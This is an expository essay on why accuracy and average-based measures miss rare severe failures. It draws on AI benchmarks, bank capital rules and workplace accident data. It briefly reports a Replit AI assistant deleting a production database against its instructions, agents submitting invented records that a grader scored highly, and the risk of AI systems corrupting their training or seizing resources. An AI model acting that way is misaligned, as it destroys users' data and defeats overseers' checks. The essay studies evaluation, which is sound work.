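# Judging Rare Severe Outcomes from Measures Dominated by Common Cases

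## Why an average can miss the outcomes that matter most

Organisations judge the safety of many activities by averages. A factory counts injuries per million hours worked, a road authority counts crashes per mile, and an artificial intelligence (AI) developer reports the percentage of tasks that a system gets right on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. Each of these numbers is a *common-case measure*, meaning that frequent and mostly minor cases determine its value. If a factory's injuries are almost all cuts and sprains, its injury count can fall year after year while the chance of an explosion stays the same. An explosion is a *severe outcome*, meaning one so harmful that its rate matters even when it is very low.

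The *use distribution* is how often each kind of case arises in real use. For a company's automated customer-service system, refund requests and changes of address might be common, and requests to delete an account rare. The *test distribution* is how often each kind of case appears in the test, which the test's writer chooses. *Severity* is how much harm one failure does, regardless of how often failures occur. The *tail* is the rare, extreme end of a distribution, here the few worst losses among a very large number of small ones.

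### Expected loss and the benchmark score

Take every kind of case $x$ that the system can meet. Let $u(x)$ be its share of real use, $f(x)$ the probability that the system fails on it, and $s(x)$ the severity of that failure. The expected loss per case is

$$L = \sum_x u(x)\,f(x)\,s(x)$$

that is, frequency in use, times probability of failure, times severity, added up over all cases. Where one kind of case can go wrong both mildly and badly, each way of going wrong gets its own term. A benchmark's error rate, which is one minus its accuracy, has a different form:

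$$E = \sum_x t(x)\,f(x)$$

Here $t(x)$ is the share of the test made up of case $x$. The formula weights each case by how often it appears in the test instead of how often it occurs in use. It also omits severity, which is equivalent to setting severity to 1 for every failure.

Risk analysts have long multiplied likelihood by severity. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) trace this practice to a 1981 paper by Kaplan and Garrick and apply it to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as editing files or issuing refunds. Insurers also multiply by usage, which turns a loss per case into a total. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring such agents, gives the basic calculation as severity × probability × usage.

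*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark failure rate to estimate a platform's yearly copyright liability. On the benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, failed in 0.6% of copyright-related attacks. The estimate assumes that about 1% of queries are attacks of the relevant kind, that 0.2% of infringements lead to litigation, that a medium-sized platform handles 3.6 million queries a year, and that damages average about $31,600. The expected liability is then roughly $14,000 a year, which Yu and colleagues offer only as an order of magnitude. The same inputs imply fewer than one paid claim every two years, so a typical year would cost nothing and an occasional one would cost tens of thousands of dollars. If damages were at the high end of the paper's range, about $2.9 million, the expected liability would be about ninety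 times higher with the same 0.6% failure rate.

Expected loss is itself an average. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, warns that it can be small while a severe outcome remains possible. The framework also asks for a separate estimate of the loss under a stated severe but plausible scenario, with no probability attached. An organisation that one bad event could ruin has reason to look at that estimate, or at tail measures, which describe only the worst cases. Expected loss is still the right place to begin, because even in simple cases it gives a very different assessment from accuracy.

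### Two systems

Suppose a company must choose between two customer-service systems and tests them on a random sample of real use. A failure that makes a clerk redo a refund has a cost of 1, and one that wipes the customer database has a cost of 1,000,000.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures at cost 1 | 5% of cases | 3% of cases |
| Failures at cost 1,000,000 | none | 1 case in 100,000 |
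| Accuracy | 95% | 96.999% |
| Expected loss per case | 0.05 | 10.03 |
| Average number of failures in a 1,000-case test | 50 | about 30 |

Accuracy ranks B first, but B's expected loss is 0.03 × 1 + 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 10.03, about 200 times A's. Only about one in 3,000 of B's failures is severe, and these severe failures account for 99.7% of its loss.

Whether B is the better choice depends on how often it fails severely and how much harm each severe failure does, and the two accuracy figures don't measure either. B's advantage on ordinary failures is worth 0.02 units of harm per case. If severe failures happen once in 100,000 cases, they outweigh that advantage when each does more than 2,000 units of harm. If each does a million units, B is the better choice only if it fails severely less than once in 50 million cases.

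Accuracy counts the wiped database as one failure, the same as the redone refund. A test of 1,000 cases is also too small to reliably reveal the severe failure, since B has about a 99% chance (0.99999 to the power 1,000) of completing it without one.

Fixing one of these problems does not fix the other. If accuracy is measured on ten million cases, about 100 severe failures will turn up among some 300,000 ordinary ones, but B will still rank first because accuracy counts every failure equally. If the test stays at 1,000 cases but records the loss from each failure, B's measured loss will be near 0.03 per case in 99 tests out of 100 and near 1,000 in the other. Over many tests the results average 10.03, but no single test gives a result close to that.

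A third fault is that most tests do not contain each kind of case in the same proportion as real use. The example leaves this out because it assumes that the proportions match. A mismatch can make the average misleading even when all failures are equally serious and there are plenty of test cases.

### Counting every failure once

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which Princeton researchers submitted to the United States standards agency, criticizes standard accuracy metrics because they "treat all failures as equivalent". An agent loses one point whether it gives an answer in the wrong format or deletes a production database. Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident in which an AI assistant from Replit, a coding platform, deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it.

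Safety benchmarks mostly do no better than skill benchmarks at separating severe failures from minor ones. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 166 rely mainly or only on the proportion of passes and failures. Just 36 distinguish levels of harm, and 14 of those include a principled reason for the levels used.

The best evidence that an average can hide severe outcomes in practice comes from medicine. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) built a benchmark from 100 consultations in which a physician had sought a specialist's advice, and had specialists rate 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. AI models score near the ceiling on traditional tests of medical knowledge, but their advice on these cases contained potentially severe errors 2.9% to 24.6% of the time, depending on the model. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions,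 such as failing to recommend a critical test, which multiple-choice questions about medical facts don't measure.

These figures describe the potential harm if a clinician followed the advice and added nothing, not injuries to patients. The automated grader also often scored an action as missing when the advice had only implied it. Doing nothing carried potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model's advice. Still, a hundred cases are enough to reveal error rates of this size. The older tests missed them because they measured something else, not because data were scarce.

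Recording severity is not enough either if the scale is too narrow. Rabanser and colleagues assign weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 to low, medium and high severity, so the worst violation counts four times as much as the mildest. If the refund is rated low and the database high, the expected harm per case is 0.0125 for customer-service system A and about 0.0075 for B, so B again scores better. Rabanser and colleagues partly guard against this by keeping safety out of their overall reliability score, because they consider violations a "tail phenomenon" that averaging would obscure. But the safety score itself still uses the narrow scale. The ranking depends on whether "high" means four times "low" or a million times "low", and the labels alone do not determine that ratio.

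### Drawing cases in the wrong proportions

Suppose now that all failures are equally serious. A system fails on 10% of refund requests and 1% of address changes, and a very large test contains equal numbers of both. The error rate on the test is 5.5%, which is correct for that mix. A company whose customers send nine refund requests for every address change will see an error rate of 9.1%, and a company with the opposite mix will see 1.9%. These differences would remain even if the test had more cases in the same proportions.

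In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, an economic analysis of how organisations choose AI systems, Gans (2026) states that a system's loss is higher in deployment than on the benchmark exactly when the tasks an organisation uses it for most are those it handles worst. Someone who knows the organisation's mix of tasks can therefore predict whether the benchmark will understate or overstate the loss. Gans concludes that providers should publish results by task category so that each buyer can weight them by its own mix of tasks.

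A related paper, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), uses a simple picture to show how such a mismatch can arise without anyone choosing a bad test. A model's knowledge is like pylons under a bridge, and the model is least reliable in the middle of a long span. If the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, an engineer who averages over spans gets 5 metres. A person walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones. Real tasks do not lie along a line, and how well the picture applies to them depends on where users' questions fall. Still, it shows that averaging over spans and averaging over distance can both be reasonable and give different results.

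A test can also overrepresent difficult cases on purpose. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that a new version of its GPT-5 model met the company's standards in 91% of cases on a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI notes that the remaining 9% does not estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use, because the company chose examples that were likely to provoke a bad response.

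OpenAI had a good reason to skew its test toward rare cases. It estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent. A random sample of 1,000 messages would contain half of one such message on average, and if messages are independent, about six in ten samples would contain none. But OpenAI also estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. With roughly 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Estimating a rate for real use from a deliberately skewed test requires importance weights, which compare each case's probability in use with its probability in the test.

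### Too few cases to contain the rare one

A test sample that accurately reflects real use includes few rare cases. The size of the test therefore limits how well an evaluator can assess them, even if the evaluator records severity properly.

Engineers often state reliability in nines. A system with three nines works 99.9% of the time and fails once in 1,000 cases, while one with five nines works 99.999% of the time and fails once in 100,000. In a test of 1,000 cases, the first has about a 37% chance of a perfect score and the second about a 99% chance. A perfect score is therefore only weak evidence about which system was tested, though their failure rates differ a hundredfold. A zero-failure bound makes this exact by giving the highest failure rate that a test with no failures still allows. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, a paper on testing language models, calls ordinary random sampling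 infeasible for such rates on a limited computing budget. It also reports that a small subset of inputs accounts for most failures, so testers can focus their search on those inputs.

Expert review of sampled answers has the same limit. Wu and colleagues note that reviewers of medical AI can judge the harm in the cases they examine but cannot systematically detect rare severe failures. Repeating tests only partly solves this problem. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, which is a good way to check whether an agent behaves consistently. One of their two benchmarks, a simulation of airline customer service, had 26 usable tasks, so five runs made 130 trials. They found that high-severity violations were rare among the strongest models, but 130 trials are too few to reliably distinguish a rate of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000, and repeating the same 26 tasks does not test other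 kinds of request.

Accuracy ranks System B higher even on the first test, before anyone has tried to raise the score. Rewarding the score can make this problem worse. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that right-or-wrong grading ranks a model that guesses when unsure above an otherwise similar one that admits its uncertainty, and that training for that grade may lead models to state falsehoods confidently.

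## Choosing a measure that registers severe outcomes

Before picking a formula, an evaluator has to decide which outcome counts as severe, how its harm compares with that of ordinary failures, how much the system will be used, and how often the outcome can be allowed to happen.

The outcome has to be described precisely enough that two people would apply the description the same way. "Data loss" is too loose for the customer-service company, because an agent that drops a digit from a phone number has lost data. "The agent deletes customer records that staff can't restore within a day" works better. It also shows that severity depends partly on things outside the AI system, such as the company's backups.

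Severity scales often consist of named levels. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adapts a four-level scale from the United States Department of Defense to grade the faults that can make an AI benchmark misleading. Experts rate each fault's severity from 0 to 1, with the top quarter of the range labeled "catastrophic" and the bottom quarter "marginally degraded". Risk is severity multiplied by likelihood. Levels like these are adequate for sorting failures but not for adding up losses, because the top of the catastrophic band is only four times the top of the marginal one.

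The tolerable rate per case depends on the volume of use. If the company handles a million cases a year and would accept one wiped database in a hundred years, its tolerable rate is one in 100 million cases. System B, which wipes the database once in 100,000 cases, would do so about ten times a year. A company with only 1,000 cases a year could run the same system and expect to lose its database once in a century. The target can also be set per hour of use. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's figure of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year and just met that target would have one such error about every 20 years.

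### When the average is enough

Some activities don't need a tail measure. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), describes the conditions for this in *Low-stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over a long period matters. That period has to be much longer than the time developers need to collect new data and retrain the system.

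Under those conditions, developers can train on the cases that actually arise and don't have to anticipate the dangerous ones. When the mix of cases changes, the system may perform badly until retraining corrects it. The errors made before then are each small, so they do little harm in total.

Christiano also gives a formal version. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected value of the future if the system outputs $y$ at step $t$ and then behaves as intended at every later step. Let $\rho$ be the largest difference that any one output can make to this value, and $k$ the number of steps before retraining can take an error into account. The low-stakes goal is to come within

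$$O(\rho k \sqrt{T})$$

of the total value that a well-behaved system would achieve over $T$ steps, where $O$ means "up to a constant factor". The shortfall per step then shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows.

The average is the right measure here because the total shortfall is a sum over decisions. Since $U_t$ assumes good behaviour after step $t$, each decision contributes one term, $U_t(y^*_t) - U_t(y_t)$, where $y^*_t$ is the output of the well-behaved system. Standard training methods keep such a sum within the bound when the loss function is convex, or bowl-shaped. The loss functions of neural networks aren't convex, but Christiano gives heuristic reasons, though no proof, to expect a similar result. He also assumes that developers have a good way to score each decision, which he regards as the main difficulty.

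A made-up example shows how $\rho$ affects the bound. Suppose there are 100 million cases, a delay of 100 cases before retraining, and the worst error does one unit of harm, equal to redoing a refund. Ignoring the constant factor, the bound on avoidable harm is 1 × 100 × 10,000 = 1 million units, or 0.01 per case. If the worst error is instead a wiped database, at a million units, the bound rises to 10,000 per case. That is about a thousand times System B's expected loss, so the guarantee is useless.

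A good backup can make an otherwise severe error recoverable. If staff can restore the database for 500 units, System B's expected loss falls to 0.035 per case, below System A's 0.05, so the more accurate system is also the better one. This holds only if the agent can't delete the backup too.

Christiano says his argument holds only if AI systems cannot corrupt their own training quickly or seize control of resources before people can respond. He adds that even if every large change takes thousands of days of tiny steps, things can still deteriorate badly if people don't understand the steps. An average of scores would not reveal this deterioration, because the people scoring each step see nothing wrong with it.

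*Low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of notes on Christiano's post, considers a harder example, in which a catastrophe needs 100 preconditions and none of them does any harm alone. The notes don't settle whether this is a low-stakes case, but it looks like a high-stakes one on Christiano's formal definition. If the system behaves well after any given step, meeting one of the first 99 preconditions does no harm, but meeting the hundredth causes the catastrophe, so $\rho$ is as large as the loss from the catastrophe.

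### Testing whether the tail dominates

When single losses vary widely, an evaluator can check how much of the total comes from the worst cases. The Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy-tailed losses, gives a useful reference. In it, the probability that a loss exceeds $x$ is $(m/x)^\alpha$, where $m$ is the smallest loss and the index $\alpha$ sets how quickly large losses become rare. A small $\alpha$ means a heavy tail. For $\alpha$ above 1, the worst fraction $f$ of cases holds this share of the total:

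$$S(f) = f^{\,1-1/\alpha}$$

A fraction $f$ of losses exceeds $m f^{-1/\alpha}$. Losses above any level average $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ times that level, and all losses together average $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ times $m$. The worst fraction $f$ of losses therefore averages $f^{-1/\alpha}$ times the overall average. Multiplying by $f$ gives its share of total losses, $f^{1-1/\alpha}$.

| Index α | Share held by worst 20% | Share held by worst 1% | Share held by worst 0.01% |
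|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 80% | 53% | 28% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 45% | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 34% | 5% | 0.2% |

The top row corresponds to the 80/20 rule. At an index of 1 or less, the mean is infinite, so an average from past records tends to keep rising as more records are added.

An evaluator applies the test by sorting the recorded losses, calculating the share of the total that comes from the worst 1%, and recalculating the average without the largest loss. If the worst 1% accounts for about 5% of the total, the average describes the losses reasonably well. If it accounts for half, the average depends mostly on a few cases, and the next record of the same length could give a very different one.

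A low share is weaker evidence than a high one. At an index of 1.16, the largest 0.1% of losses hold 39% of the total, yet a record of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing none of them. The test also needs a realistic scale for losses. On Rabanser and colleagues' four-to-one scale, the worst 1% of violations can never hold more than about 4% of the total, so the test would give a reassuring result however severe the real harm was.

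### Six measures compared

Suppose two systems, C and D, each produce no loss in 90% of cases and a loss of 10 in another 9%. In the remaining 1%, the loss is 20 for C and 10,000 for D. Deletion requests make up 2% of cases. Half of them produce these largest losses, and the other half produce no loss.

| Measure | Definition | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Total loss divided by number of cases | 1.1 | 100.9 |
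| Exceedance rate | Share of cases that lose more than a threshold, here 1,000 | 0 | 1% |
| 99% quantile, or value at risk | Smallest loss that at least 99% of cases stay at or below | 10 | 10 |
| 99% expected shortfall | Average loss in the worst 1% of cases | 20 | 10,000 |
| Worst-group score | Average loss in the group of cases with the highest average, here deletion requests | 10 | 5,000 |
| Probability of at least one severe event | Chance that a batch of cases contains a loss above 1,000, here for 100 cases | 0 | 63% |

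The 99% quantile is 10 for both systems and would stay at 10 even if D lost ten million in its worst cases. It marks where the worst 1% of outcomes begins and doesn't measure how severe they are.

The mean does separate C from D, but not D from a system that loses 100.9 every time. A company with reserves of 5,000 could cover the steady system's losses between top-ups, but one bad case from D would bankrupt it.

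Expected shortfall depends heavily on the fraction chosen. Among the worst 1% of System B's cases, one in a thousand is a wiped database and the rest are redone refunds, so the average is about 1,001. The worst 1 in 100,000 cases average a million. If the fraction is much larger than the rate of severe outcomes, ordinary failures lower the average.

An exceedance rate is easier to count and explain, and it can be compared directly with a tolerable rate. But it depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 15 instead of 1,000, C and D both have a rate of 1%.

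The worst-group score's usefulness depends on how the evaluator groups the cases. If severe losses are spread evenly across the groups, every group's average will be close to the overall mean, and the score will add nothing. It is most useful when the evaluator already suspects which users or requests fare badly.

The probability of at least one severe event in $N$ independent cases is $1-(1-p)^N$, where $p$ is the rate per case. This measure suits an organisation that couldn't survive even one such event. At the tolerable rate of one in 100 million, a million cases carry about a 1% chance. Independence is a strong assumption for AI systems, because many copies of one model share the same flaws. If failures come in clusters, the expected number stays the same, but fewer years have failures and those years have more of them.

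None of these measures makes up for missing data. If a 1,000-case test contains none of System B's severe failures, the measured expected shortfall for the worst 1% is 1 instead of 1,001.

### Why bank regulators replaced value at risk

The best-documented large change of measure took place in banking. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes international standards for the capital that banks hold against losses. Its rules for trading losses long relied on 99% value at risk, but the capital they required proved too small in the 2008 financial crisis.

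In its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013), the Basel Committee explained that it was moving from value at risk to expected shortfall because value at risk failed to capture tail risk and gave banks an incentive to take more of it. For example, a trader who sells insurance against a market crash collects a small premium on most days and loses a very large sum on perhaps one day in 500. The 99% quantile can stay where it was, so under value at risk the position needs little or no extra capital. The Basel Committee (2016) kept the change in its revised framework.

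The new measure is 97.5% expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of outcomes. The Basel Committee chose the lower percentage because it would capture broadly the same amount of risk as 99% value at risk. When losses follow a normal distribution, the two measures are nearly equal, with value at risk at 2.33 standard deviations and expected shortfall at 2.34. When losses have heavy tails, expected shortfall is larger, and the ratio rises as the tail gets heavier. With Pareto losses, it is 1.1 times value at risk at an index of 3, 1.6 times at 1.5, and 3.3 times at 1.16. The change would therefore leave capital requirements about the same for banks with ordinary risks and raise them for banks with heavy-tailed risks.

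A change of formula would have done little if banks had kept calculating it from calm years. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the rules effective from January 2023, a bank must calibrate expected shortfall to the most severe 12 months in a record that reaches back at least to 2007. Many current risk factors have no price history that long. The bank therefore calculates the stressed figure for a reduced set of factors and scales it up by the ratio of the full set to the reduced set in recent data:

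$$ES = ES_{\text{reduced, stressed}} \times \frac{ES_{\text{full, current}}}{ES_{\text{reduced, current}}}$$

Under the rules, this ratio can raise the figure but never lower it. For risks that a bank can't model properly, it must calculate the loss in a stress scenario, and if supervisors reject the scenario, it must assume the maximum possible loss. A lack of data can therefore raise a bank's estimate, whereas a kind of case that is missing from an AI benchmark adds nothing to the measured failure rate.

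The main objection to expected shortfall is that it is harder to estimate and to check against events. In a year of 250 trading days, the worst 2.5% are about six days, and one very large loss can dominate their average. Value at risk depends on the rank of the losses, so the largest can double without changing it. The Basel Committee nevertheless predicted that 97.5% expected shortfall would give generally more stable results and often be less sensitive to extreme outliers. Averaging six days smooths out noise when the losses are similar in size, but with a heavy tail they aren't, so the objection is stronger.

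Checking a forecast against later losses, which banks call backtesting, is simple for value at risk because each day's loss either exceeds the forecast or doesn't. At 99%, losses should exceed it on about two or three days a year. A forecast of expected shortfall concerns the average size of the worst losses, so only a few days a year bear on it. The Basel Committee responded by having banks calculate capital from expected shortfall but backtest the bank-wide model against 99% value at risk. Risk.net's *In-depth introduction* to expected shortfall reported that this combination "looks odd to some". The compromise is workable, but a model can predict the number of bad days correctly, pass the test, and still badly underestimate how much the bank loses on them. The rules also require value at risk for measuring losses from borrowers who default.

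### How AI evaluation handles severity now

AI safety benchmarks rarely use any tail measure. Yu and colleagues conducted a scoping review, which maps a field, of 210 benchmarks intended to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They recorded which risks each benchmark covers, how it quantifies them and how it connects its scores to real-world harm.

Besides the heavy reliance on pass rates, they found that 170 of the benchmarks test only for risks their designers had defined in advance. Another 33 search for new forms of risks that people already understand. Five cover problems that researchers have documented but safety testing usually overlooks, and two look for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Most benchmarks (186) use a fixed set of test data, and 143 test single exchanges instead of longer interactions. Most (198) also acknowledge uncertainty in some way, typically with a disclaimer.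 These figures count every benchmark equally, regardless of how many developers use it.

The main score of AIR 2024, a benchmark that Yu and colleagues examine in detail, leaves out severity even though the benchmark's design includes it. Its designers sorted risks into categories from government regulations and company policies, and linked them to the European Union's tiers of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. Each answer then gets 0 for harmful compliance, 0.5 for an ambiguous response or 1 for a refusal, and the main result is the percentage of refusals. Helping with a request in the lowest tier therefore lowers that percentage as much as helping with one in the highest.

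Yu and colleagues recommend that designers state whether the steps on a severity scale represent equal intervals, multiples, or a threshold beyond which harm is catastrophic. They also propose treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in deployment and adding a safety margin. That proposal is sound when a benchmark has gaps in coverage, but it fails when the benchmark consists of attacks. In their copyright example, only about 1% of queries are attacks, so the failure rate over all queries is about a hundred times lower than the benchmark's.

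Rabanser and colleagues offer a broader set of twelve metrics for agents, grouped under four headings. Consistency measures whether repeated runs give the same result by similar steps and at similar cost. Robustness measures whether performance holds up under technical faults, changes in data formats and rewording of the instructions. Predictability compares an agent's stated confidence with its success, and safety covers rule violations and the harm they do. Ten of the twelve metrics ignore harm. An agent that fails a task in all five runs gets a perfect score for consistency of outcome on that task, while one that succeeds in four out of five gets 0.36.

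They applied these metrics to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on a customer-service simulation and on a benchmark of general assistant tasks. Over those 24 months, reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose. The models' stated confidence came closer to their actual success rates, but many models still failed when an instruction was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rule violations became much less frequent. The most common violation in the customer-service simulation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

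To score safety, a language model reads the record of each task and looks for violations of stated rules, such as a requirement to verify the customer's identity. The worst violation in a task sets that task's weight, from 0.25 to 1. The safety score is

$$1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

This score is one minus a mean loss, so it has the weaknesses of both a mean and the narrow scale. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4%.

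The harm component, which is one minus the average severity among tasks with a violation, can be misleading on its own. An agent with one high-severity violation and no others scores 0. If it also commits three low-severity violations, its score rises to about 0.56, even though its behaviour is worse. Rabanser and colleagues found generally high harm scores, which means that most violations were mild. This doesn't mean that severe ones were rare enough, and they stress that even infrequent severe violations can do serious damage.

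Expected shortfall has begun to appear in agent benchmarks. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on retrieving trade records from a simulated online service that injects faults and duplicate rows. Each model did each of five tasks ten times. Scores range from 0 to 1, based on how well the submitted records match the correct ones. Their CVaR@0.2 is the expected shortfall for the worst 20% of a model's runs, which is the average of its ten lowest scores.

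| | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.930 | 0.924 |
| Average of worst 20% of runs | 0.720 | 0.799 |
| Worst run | 0.00 | 0.787 |
| Share of runs scoring at least 0.9 | 72% | 60% |

The means are almost equal, but GPT-5 sometimes failed completely, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. A user who needs near-perfect output and can rerun a failed job might still prefer GPT-5, because it reached 0.9 more often. The evidence for the difference in expected shortfall is weak, because if one of GPT-5's runs that scored zero had scored 0.9, the average of its ten worst runs would have been about 0.80 and the gap would have disappeared.

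Zhang and colleagues traced total failures by an older model, GPT-4o, on one task to how it requested data. The model requested page 0, and whether it ever tried a different page number determined the outcome in all 30 repeat runs. Such low scores point to a fixable fault, which a mean of 0.805 doesn't reveal.

A tail measure also depends on a scoring rule that can detect the failure. The benchmark's original rule checked mainly the format of a submission and the agent's own account of its work, and it gave the same score, 0.987, to a correct set of records and an invented one. Expected shortfall calculated from those scores would have counted fabricated submissions among the best runs. The corrected scores can't fall below zero, so an agent that returns nothing and one that also damages the database are indistinguishable unless someone records the damage separately.

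### Choosing severity weights

Critics of severity weights object that someone has to invent them. In 22 of the 36 benchmarks that distinguish levels of harm, the levels rest on the designers' judgement or a language model's labels, or have no stated basis. People also disagree about harm, but Yu and colleagues argue that when demographic groups rate the same scenario differently, the disagreement is informative because it shows whose values a scale reflects. They also warn that severity scales could become standards too early, or serve organisations that only want to appear compliant.

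All of this is also true of a benchmark without weights. Counting every failure once means judging a wiped database to be exactly as bad as a redone refund, a ratio hardly anyone would defend if they had to write it down. Evidence can establish how much money or staff time each failure uses up, but neither evidence nor equal weights can settle how to compare a lost medical record with an hour of a clerk's work.

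One practical advantage of equal weights is that nobody can adjust them after seeing the results. An evaluator who uses unequal weights can get the same protection by publishing them before the test. Publishing the number of failures at each severity level afterwards lets others apply their own weights.

Often the exact weights don't matter. System A is the better choice as long as one wiped database counts for more than 2,000 redone refunds, so a manager who puts the ratio at 10,000 and one who puts it at ten million can agree on System A. People can check whether their disagreement affects the choice by calculating the ratio at which the ranking changes.

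Some organisations refuse to trade severe outcomes against ordinary ones at any ratio. Rabanser and colleagues take a similar position when they treat any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint. The customer-service company could reject every system that wipes the database more than once in 100 million cases, then choose the one with the lowest average loss among the rest. This rule also involves a value judgement, because being safer than the limit doesn't count in a system's favour, and a system slightly over the limit is rejected however much it would save on refunds.

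## Testing whether small failures predict large ones

A company that tolerates one wiped database in 100 million cases can't check its rate by waiting for wipes to happen. It needs a proxy that is common enough to measure and that rises and falls with the severe outcome. Small failures of the same system are the obvious candidate. If wrong refunds always outnumbered wiped databases by 10,000 to one, a company that saw 100 wrong refunds in a million cases could infer a wipe rate of one in 100 million without losing a database. Workplace safety managers have relied on a similar assumption for most of a century.

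### Heinrich's triangle

Herbert Heinrich, an assistant superintendent at the Travelers Insurance Company, claimed in his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention* that for every accident causing a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Safety managers usually draw the ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top. The Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life* explains that Heinrich's no-injury accidents were unintended events that damaged equipment or materials and might have hurt someone but didn't.

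Heinrich took his figures from the insurer's files and from records at industrial sites. Accounts differ on whether he used about 50,000 reports or more than 75,000, and the files are lost, so nobody can check. Fred Manuele, a safety engineer who reviewed Heinrich's work in 2002, doubted that anyone in 1926 could have collected records in which ten of every eleven accidents hurt no one. In 1966 Frank Bird analysed 1.7 million reports from almost 300 companies and found different ratios, with 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of damage and 600 near misses for each serious injury.

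The ratio led to the stronger claim that a company that halves its minor accidents will also roughly halve its major ones. Some accounts attribute this claim to Heinrich. *Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015), an article on European accident data, interprets his aim more modestly, as showing that people can learn from the many minor accidents how to prevent serious ones. The ratio alone doesn't imply the stronger claim. It describes a collection of accidents and can stay the same for years simply because the mix of hazards does.

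The argument for the stronger claim is that small and large failures share causes. If a worker on a scaffold drops a wrench, it may land on bare ground, bruise a shoulder or fracture a skull, depending on who is standing below. Each drop has about the same chance of killing someone, so halving the number of drops should halve the deaths from dropped wrenches. Drops are also common enough to count. Heinrich believed that most accidents work this way, with the same main causes producing both harmless and disastrous ones. Even accidents that look quite different could share causes such as short staffing or poor training.

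### What accident records show

The best evidence that small failures predict large ones comes from mining. In *The safety triangle*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN, Patrick Yorio of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health describes a study he led, which found that less severe events in a mine help predict a later fatal event there. An inspector without time to visit every mine could use this to choose which ones to visit. But the mine's manager can't conclude from it that preventing the minor events would prevent the death, since a badly run mine may have more of both for separate reasons.

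Statistics from most countries also have the triangle's general shape, with many minor accidents and few fatal ones. This is weak evidence that minor and fatal accidents share causes, because any collection of hazards produces the same shape if serious accidents are rarer than minor ones.

The ratios vary widely. A 1991 study of work in confined spaces, such as tanks, found only 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death. British data from the mid-1990s showed 207 major injuries, 1,402 injuries causing at least three days off work and 2,754 minor injuries for each death. A manager who assumed Heinrich's ratio of 29 minor injuries per major injury for work inside a tank would badly underestimate the danger.

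Trends provide more direct evidence on the stronger claim. In the oil and gas industry, deaths stopped falling for five to eight years before 2010 even though minor accidents fell significantly. The Safety Mag reported that, in injury statistics more generally, minor injuries declined steadily while serious ones stayed level. Sceptics quoted in ISHN's *Preventing death on the job* argued that figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics don't appear to fit the theory either.

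These trends may have arisen because workers reported fewer minor injuries rather than suffering fewer, or because dangerous jobs became a larger share of the work. In either case, minor injuries and deaths could still share causes in some jobs. But neither explanation makes the minor-injury count a reliable proxy for deaths, because a manager who relied on its fall to judge the risk of death would still have been wrong.

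### The Texas City refinery

*Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, describes an accident at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas. On 23 March 2005, operators restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into the 170-foot tower without drawing any out, while faulty instruments failed to show the rising level. Liquid overflowed into a pipe, relief valves opened, and the liquid reached a drum whose vent stack led to the open air instead of to a flare. The liquid shot out of the stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling diesel truck probably ignited. The explosion and fires killed 15 people in or near temporary trailers and injured another 180.

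In July 2004 the site's managers reported a "best ever" recordable injury rate to the head of BP's refining business. Six days before the explosion, the site's manager told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 "may be the best ever".

Other records, however, showed signs of danger. Losses of containment, in which a substance escapes from the equipment meant to hold it, rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. In the five years before the explosion, liquid rose above the range of the tower's level gauge in more than three-quarters of startups, and operators didn't report it. The unit's vent system had been involved in eight earlier incidents, and BP investigated only two of them as safety incidents.

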